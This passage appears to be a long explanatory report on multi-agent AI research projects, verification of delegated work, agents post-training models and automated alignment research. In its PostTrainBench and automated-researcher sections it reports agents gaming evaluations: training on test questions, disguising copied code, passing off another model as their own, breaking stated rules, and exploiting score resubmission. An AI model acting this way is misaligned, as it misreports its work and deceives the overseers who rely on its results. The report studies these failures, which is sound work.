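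On September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents using a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nobody knew whether smooth flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, so OpenAI asked some groups to prove that it does and others to prove that it can fail to. It also posed easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that one in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution.

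They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. It had about 10,000 agents and finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, more than twenty times as many as the first Fermat project. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

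The proof settles a question that had been open for about 90 years, but its origins are in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI models to study similar breakdowns. They had proved one for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, extending a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. Buckmaster objected that very few people were trying to solve Navier–Stokes with an outside force, and that OpenAI started only after it heard of the pair's progress. The pair had also put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

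OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour it heard was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was public, and notes that its own Euler result involves no force. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

### A search for new enzymes

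Two weeks later a similar dispute arose in biology. Anthropic had about 950 agents spend 21 hours searching DNA databases for unfamiliar reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One came from viruses that infect bacteria and lay beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent noticed the repeats by eye.

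Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists chose the type of data and the kind of discovery to look for, and people do all the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, so its value is uncertain.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, says that a team there had already found essentially the same thing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery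 is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

### Checks, separate parts and human choices

The projects differ in how much a machine could check, how easily the work divided, and how much people decided for the agents.

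| Project | Mechanical check | How the work divided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Partial: code compiles, pages match images | By component, with frequent overlaps | Instructions, revised between runs |
| C compiler | Strong: test suites and GCC | By failing test, until the Linux kernel | Tests and some of the design |
| Fermat, 11 days | Complete for proofs | By statement, as agents split them | The goal and some priorities |
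| Fermat, 28.7 hours | Complete for proofs | By statement, from 60 milestones | Milestones, definitions and roles |
| Navier–Stokes | Complete for the final proof | By approach, with ideas pooled | Problems, variants and changes of direction |
| Enzyme search | None for function or novelty | By section of data | The field and type of target |

A complete check catches errors and also lets agents build on each other's work. Once Lean accepts a theorem, every agent can rely on it without knowing who proved it or how, and later work cannot break it. The compiler had good tests, but each new feature could still undo earlier progress, and by the end this happened so often that adding agents would probably not have helped. The enzyme search did not need such a check while it ran, because its parts did not build on each other. People have to test the resulting list in the laboratory, so checking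 it can go only as fast as laboratory work.

The work divided well partly because people made it divisible. The Linux kernel was a single task for 16 agents until Carlini used GCC to break it up, and Cursor's planners produced overlapping parts until Lin made them settle shared design questions first. For Navier–Stokes, nobody could have listed the parts in advance. The 10,000 agents were probably useful mostly because they could try many approaches at once, which uses far more tokens than dividing up the work of a known one.

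Human choices are the hardest of the three to measure, because a brief suggestion can save months of work. Telling some agents to look for a breakdown under an outside force takes one sentence, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on that route. Counting agents or hours doesn't show who deserves credit for such an idea. The prompts would be better evidence, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used.

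## Judging the work that comes back

Most delegated work has no check as good as Lean was for the Fermat projects. The lead agent has to decide whether a report, a design or a translated file is good enough to build on, and it can use only as much delegated work as it can judge.

### How a weak check limits a project

Suppose subagents get 60% of their parts right, and a checker, either the lead agent or a separate one, accepts 90% of the right parts and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 parts, the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 82% of the 66 accepted parts are right. If a project needs 20 such parts and a single wrong one spoils it, its chance of working is about 2% (0.818²⁰).

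If the checker accepts only 5% of the wrong parts and still accepts 90% of the right ones, 54 of the 56 parts that pass are right, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 48%. The system needs only about 36 attempts to get 20 accepted parts, up from about 30.

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that an accepted part is right = odds that a submitted part is right × (share of right parts accepted / share of wrong parts accepted)

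Before checking, the odds that a subagent's part is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance by the lax checker multiplies these odds by 3, and acceptance by the strict one multiplies them by 18. With the lax checker, the subagents would have to get 90% of their parts right, instead of 60%, to match the strict checker's result. Nearly all the benefit comes from rejecting wrong work. If the lax checker accepted every right part instead of 90% of them, the project's chance of success would rise only from 1.8% to 2.6%.

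The lead agent can combine three parts accepted by the lax checker, or 19 accepted by the strict one, and still have an even chance that all of them are right. For an even chance that all 200 files of the translation are right, the checker could accept no more than about one wrong file in 200.

A second check helps if it catches faults the first one misses. If the lax checker's mistakes were random, requiring every part to pass two checks would let through 9% of the faulty parts, and the 20-part project would work 24% of the time. If both checks overlook the same faults, as two copies of one model may, the project still works 2% of the time.

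### What each kind of check misses

A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, but it only checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, which may not express what the owner wanted. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This is less of a risk for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. To use a proof checker on the 200-file program, somebody would have to write a formal specification of everything the program should do, and the checker could not find mistakes in that specification.

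A test suite runs the program only on chosen inputs, so it can miss faults that appear only on others. It also doesn't show whether the code is readable or fits in with the rest of the project. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change without allowing for other solutions.

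A second model can assess almost anything, including a written report, but it may be too lenient. At first, Anthropic's checking agents found real faults but approved the work anyway. The research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A checker running on the same model as the subagent may therefore favour the subagent's work.

Human reviewers are more likely to know what the owner wants and what will be hard to maintain, but they are slow, often disagree, and don't always review the work. *Coding Agents*, Amplifying's set of statistics on programming agents, reports that 44% of 230 agent-written changes accepted by established software projects in May and June 2026 had no recorded human reviewer. The sample is small, and whoever started the agent may have read the code without leaving a record. As the volume grows, reading everything becomes impossible,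 as it was with the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof. Anthropic warns that if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models are doing what people intend.

### Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured how often reviewers reject code that has passed its tests. In each SWE-bench Verified task, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and a program grades the repair by running tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the repairs had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a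 person had written each repair.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had previously accepted. This time they accepted 68% of them, although they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. METR used the 68% as its baseline, so a model whose repairs the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

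Some of the rejected repairs were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, so the tests had missed faults in what the code did as well as in how it was written. The tests rarely rejected valid repairs. METR had maintainers review repairs that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, and they found a valid repair for only one.

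If half of the parts that pass their tests are fit to keep, the chance that four of them are all fit is only about 6%. A managed project should do better, because the agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. A lead agent could probably make many of the repairs acceptable by sending them back with comments, but it would first have to find the problems the maintainers found.

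The gap may also have grown as models improved. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

### Tasks that only people can grade

Some work has no tests to pass. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, included judgment tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

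In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers do this kind of work themselves, so they were judging whether they would use the results. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. METR had used a similar task in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of already rated arguments against which a model's scores can be compared. The scoring task is closer to what a lead agent does when it has to assess a subagent's reasoning without a test.

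Published accounts of the design task seem to contradict each other. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

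These statements are probably about different things. The position relative to the bar seems to be a grade for the general standard of a model's designs, while usefulness is a yes-or-no judgment about each one. A design can be close to professional standard and still not be worth running, for instance because it measures something METR already knows how to measure. A borderline grade is also easy to report as a failure to clear the bar. The usefulness result matters more to somebody thinking of delegating such a task, because METR's staff got no evaluation they wanted. The grades are better evidence of progress, and they rose a good deal in one year.

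Other METR evaluations show the same contrast between checkable work and judgment. METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) found that the model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's June progress report (2026) says that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

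### Why judgment may lag behind

The usual explanation is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate quickly and reliably for a very large number of attempts. A test suite or a proof checker can supply one. No comparable check exists for the choice of a research direction, because the results may take months to arrive, and even then it may be unclear whether the choice or the execution was responsible. Developers can have another model grade the attempts, but training will then also reward any bad work that the grader accepts.

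Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. On three of four measures of ability, progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to use more reinforcement learning. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

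The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although a computer can score it too. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their training at conditions like these, but adds that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If that explanation is right, automatic scoring makes fast progress possible but does not guarantee it. Epoch AI measured no judgment tasks, so its results cannot show how far progress on those tasks lags behind.

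The design grades indicate that judgment is improving too. But there is much less evidence of this than of progress on checkable work, where the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limits the claim to verifiable tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. People have to grade each result, which limits the number of results, and the graders may disagree.

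### Choosing between proposals

A lead agent also has to judge which of several plans to pursue before any work begins. A bad choice can waste all the work that follows. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals. They warn that research agents without a reliable first filter may produce flawed work on a larger scale.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) was an early test of this ability. It has more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the online marketplace Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. The model writes code for some tasks, and for the manager tasks it picks the best of the technical proposals for a job. Its pick counts as right if the original hiring manager chose the same proposal. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.9% of the manager tasks and passed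 26.2% of the coding tasks, and takes this as a sign that models evaluate better than they write code.

The two percentages are not really comparable, because a model that picks proposals at random will sometimes be right, while random code almost never works. The manager's choice is also an imperfect standard, since a rejected proposal might have worked just as well.

A newer paper, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails in real use. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

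In their first scores, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

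Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and every other model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general agent benchmarks, so being good at carrying out tasks did not make them good at choosing tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. The test came out in August, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

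In the odds calculation, approval from a judge that is right 60% of the time on good and bad work alike multiplies the odds that the work is good by 1.5. Approval from one that is right 77% of the time multiplies them by about 3.3. By this rough comparison, even the human experts were only slightly better than the lax checker, although the pairs were selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. The standard is also human opinion, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

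One reason Baig and colleagues found for the models' low scores is that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The scores already average over both orders, so a lead agent should not expect to beat them by asking once in each order and averaging the answers.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the marking guide in their prompt included an instruction not to. This lowered their scores most when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its 60% overall score comes from the same runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Removing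 the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a lead agent comparing several answers to one brief is in the same position and could try judging them without seeing the brief.

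## Agents that train other models

If none of the models a lead agent can call does a certain job well, however carefully it writes the brief, the agent may be able to train one that does. Moonshot's staff trained a model to delegate, but agents can now do much of this kind of training themselves. They usually start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Post-training is the work of turning a base model into a useful assistant.

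### The training loop

Suppose the owner of the 200-file program has thousands of similar files to translate and wants a small model that is cheap to run for the routine ones. The agent first has to choose a way to measure the skill, such as the share of files whose Rust version gives the same outputs as the Python original. It then needs training examples. It can collect existing translations, or have a stronger model write new ones and keep those that pass their tests.

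Next the agent writes and runs the training code. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model until it tends to reproduce the examples. The agent then tests the trained model on files that were not among the examples and decides what to try next. It might change the data, the method or the length of training, depending on how much time and money it has left.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of an agent training another model. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the run timed out 38% of the way through. The full run would have taken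 almost 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out in the first few minutes. With under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, fixed a missing configuration file and measured a score of 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's model use cost $4.62, and renting the processor cost up to about $30 more.

An agent often has to diagnose a problem before it can choose the next trial well. In a log from *Athanor* (2026), a system for post-training research, an agent twelve hours into its work investigated why many of a model's test answers ran past the length limit. It compressed the last 6,000 characters of each of these answers, and if they shrank to under 15% of their original size, it concluded that the model was repeating itself. The model had practised on answers that it generated with some randomness, but in the test it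 always chose the most likely next token, and 25 steps of training had not reduced the problem in the test. The agent rewrote the training code so that the model generated a quarter of its practice answers as it did in the test, then restarted the run with the new code.

### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues' benchmark consists of 28 assignments like the one given to Opus 4.5. Each assignment pairs one of four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and medical advice. The agent gets ten hours, internet access and one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, but no starter code or data. People chose the goal and the measure, and the agent decides everything else, except that it may not train on the test questions, alter the grading or submit a different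 model. Another model checks the agent's code for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training adds less.

| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
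| Base models shown a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Developers' own tuned versions | 51.1% |

The best agent's score more than doubled in about six months, but showing the base models a few examples produced most of the same gain. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% mainly by correcting this. Opus 4.6 raised the average score on function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, but it reached only 5.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 29.2% for the official versions.

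In three cases, a model trained by an agent beat the official version. On function calling, SmolLM3-3B scored 91% instead of 84%, and Gemma-3-4B scored 89% instead of 67%. Gemma also improved slightly on a science test. The official versions took far more computation, but their developers wanted them to be good at many things, while the agents trained for one test at a time. The 89% is also less certain because the agent that achieved it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on the answers to the same test in other runs. The test's publisher had stored those answers under the label "train". The checking model should have caught any run that did this, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss violations.

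A later audit of newly tested agents found 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 studied the marking criteria of the medical test and wrote training data to match them. After several failed attempts with another base model, it submitted the developer's tuned version as its own work.

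After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. By the seventh hour, after several failures, it had violated this restriction, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context window, as rules did in Salle and colleagues' tests of compaction.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations (12 in 84 runs). But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%) and no violations, so the number of violations may depend more on how each company trains its models than on ability.

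### Newer models and other kinds of AI engineering

METR's RE-Bench (2024), an early test of this sort of work, gave agents and human experts seven research-engineering tasks under the same conditions. Later tests use larger tasks and much stronger agents. Some developers have raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that keeps a tree of all the data experiments so far, and another that gives the agent fixed procedures for data preparation, training and evaluation.

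*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) compares agents with strong human work on six tasks in building AI systems. At least one agent beat the human baseline on five of them. On the sixth, post-training, three agents running proprietary models roughly matched the baseline and none beat it. In training a model from scratch, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the human baseline.

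Agents do especially well when the aim is speed. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) gave them eight hours to speed up software that trains or runs models, with fixed quality requirements. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 16 of 20 tasks and used less than half the allotted time on average. Its median speedup was about a third.

Even when agents are scored on speed, the choice of measure matters. Two agents in *Singularity-Bench* wrote software for running models that processed 8% and 19% more text per second than SGLang, an established program. With SGLang, 90% of requests received their first output within 12 seconds. Opus 5.5's software cut that time to half a second, while GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled it to 24 seconds. A score based only on text per second would have counted both as improvements.

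### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built the best-known research loop, autoresearch. The user writes instructions in plain English, and the agent edits a program that trains a small language model. Each run lasts a fixed time, typically five minutes, and is scored on how well the trained model predicts text it was not trained on. If a change improves the score, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent reverts it and tries something else. VentureBeat reports that an agent completed 126 experiments in one night.

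Karpathy also ran the loop for two days on nanochat, training code that he had already spent a long time improving. He chose the question and the measure used to judge the results. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent found about 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. A 3% success rate would be poor for a human researcher, but it was acceptable for the agent because each failure took only a few minutes.

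The agent must also be unable to change the measure. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people again set the tasks and scores, and a separate program measures every trial, so an agent can't print a better score or report a false running time. An agent can still memorise answers, however. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly et al. (2026) gave two coding agents a loop modelled on Karpathy's, using recordings of Quran recitation as data. The agents could see the test but not change it. One agent wrote answers into its program in all three runs, and the other never did.

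### Why the best of many trials looks too good

A research loop can mislead an honest agent too. Suppose an agent trains 20 variants of a model and tests each on the same number of questions, 200, and that every variant would get 50% right on an unlimited supply of questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The agent will therefore report a best score of about 56.6%, which is 6.6 points too high, even though it has improved nothing. With 150 variants, the error is about 9 points. In practice the error is smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, but it does not disappear.

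Random variation can also hide real improvements. If one of the 20 variants were truly three points better than the others, it would come first only about one time in five. Agents often work with even less evidence. In a log from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol doubled one part of the training data, then dropped the change after the trained model got 8 of 30 programming tasks right. The standard error of that score is about 8 percentage points, so the agent could easily have discarded a useful change.

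A held-out test corrects the inflated score. The agent, or preferably somebody else, sets aside a second group of questions that aren't used to choose the variant, and tests only the winner on them. The luck that put the winner first doesn't carry over to new questions, so it scores 50% on them on average. With 200 questions, that score still has a standard error of 3.5 points. The held-out test doesn't improve the choice of variant. That would take more questions in the first test, where four times as many would halve the standard error.

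The correction works only if the agent doesn't use the held-out result to choose again. If it tests 20 variants on the held-out questions and reports the best score, that score will also be 6.6 points too high.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic tried research loops on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In the first study, from April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers chose this question and the measure, the share of the performance gap recovered:

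(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, vague starting direction helped, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. A fixed workflow made their results worse because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before a large one.

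The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so the test was no longer truly held out. One agent trained a model with many random seeds (arbitrary starting values that make otherwise identical runs differ), then kept the luckiest result and built on it. Agents also changed single predictions to see whether the score rose, which revealed the right answers. Wen and colleagues foresaw none of these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

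The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat high, but the best method also did well on new kinds of data. Anthropic reports that the method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made the programming results worse. One of the leading methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. This was a single, simple trial, but it suggests that some of the agents' discoveries depended on the small models used to develop them.

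*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar method to ten known faults, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. People again chose the faults and the benchmarks. Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each fault, and every trial had about 30 minutes on one processor. To limit selection error, the researchers kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents. Because they used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, its scores could also overstate how well the chosen method worked, so they then separately audited the model's behaviour in conversation. The chosen methods reduced nearly all the faults in that audit too.

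The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that had one, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured the agents. The people had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so, as the paper acknowledges, "biased upwards". The study is better evidence for the value of running many trials than for the quality of the agents' ideas. However, starting agents from the human proposals did not improve their results.

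Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent deliberately exploited selection error by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably a little high because Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its data, and it covers only the faults that people had told Sonnet 5 to fix.

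### Research without a ready-made score

Agents now gather data, write and repair training code, and run experiments with little help. They choose the next trial well when each trial takes few resources and is scored quickly. People chose the goal in all of these projects, so the projects don't show whether agents can do that well.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, kept pursuing dead ends and managed their resources badly. A second model in another harness failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, but in *Can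 AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval.

R&D World reports that the agents' own reviews never recommended accepting the work over dozens of rounds of revision, and raised many of the problems that human reviewers found later. The agents mostly failed to fix these problems. When several review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

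Agents similarly exploit faulty measures. In Wen and colleagues' study, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so the test could not show whether a training method worked. The agent used this flaw to raise its score, whereas a good researcher would have reported it.

Agents also have trouble using all the time they are given. In PostTrainBench, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents in the successful loops could recover from a bad choice within minutes, but Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, where each trial may be long and expensive. An agent that can run only a few such trials has to predict which will succeed, and most models in *TASTE*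 did little better than guessing when they compared research proposals.

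## Whether a limited assistant can direct more capable agents

Most of the lead agents in the largest projects were among their developers' strongest models, and they worked for hours or days. Some people who work on AI safety would prefer a more limited system in that role, such as a conversational assistant that answers questions and gives advice but doesn't act for long on its own. It may be easier to align than an agent that works for a week, mostly unobserved. A person can read each of the assistant's answers before anyone acts on it, and developers can train it on short replies that people can judge.

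A large project takes thousands of actions. If people carry them out on the assistant's advice, the project moves at their pace. If the assistant hands the work to more capable agents, its usefulness depends on how well it can specify that work and judge the results, and its limits may make it bad at both.

### When people carry out the advice

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would also carry out the best action it found. Calculating an action and carrying it out are separate steps in nearly all software, so he expected developers to be able to leave out the second.

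The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents. Part of the argument applies Amdahl's law, with a person as the sequential step. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. With enough agents, the 200-file translation could take as little as two and a half hours, but if a person had to install and run each file by hand, at six minutes a file, that alone would take 20 hours.

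The person may also stop adding anything. In chess events that let people play with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can improve its answers by choosing what to read next, how long to think, which experiment to run and which data to learn from. An agent can also act as a tool by only replying, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

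Critics of this argument point out that there are many degrees of autonomy between giving advice and acting without limits. Trading programs act without waiting for people, but they can take only a few kinds of action. A model that picks its own training examples is also acting, yet it gains no power over the outside world. Others argue that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which requires no agency. This argument was more convincing before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents.

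People could also make only the important decisions themselves. The owner of the 200-file program might settle five design questions and inspect the result, which would take an hour or two instead of 20. Something else would then have to do the remaining work. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related point that if a tool is asked for the best plan within its owner's resources, that plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of those resources. An assistant asked for the fastest way to translate 200 files would probably recommend using agents.

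### Copies of one assistant

One proposal is to get more work out of the assistant without making any copy more capable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Each copy does a short piece of work, such as dividing a question or combining a few answers, but together the copies can do a great deal. If every copy asks ten questions, a tree with four levels below Hugh involves 11,111 short sessions.

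Iterated amplification trains a real model to approximate such a tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how to build a training signal for hard problems from the solutions to easier ones. A person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model, each of which takes a subquestion. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that model for harder questions. The person never has to judge an answer without help, even as the questions get harder. The researchers tested the method on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person.

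Those problems divide neatly, but many others may not. Suppose a business owner with no legal training needs a contract. A lawyer would rely on years of study. Copies of the owner could each read one statute and answer questions about it, but the owner would still have to know which questions to ask. Supporters of HCH hope that a large enough tree of copies could match a person who had time to learn the law. Critics see no reason to think that many short sessions can replace years of study.

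Errors would also add up. If each session were 99.9% accurate and no errors were corrected, the whole tree would be right about once in 67,000 attempts, so many of the copies would have to spend their time checking the others' work.

### Early tests of splitting up thought

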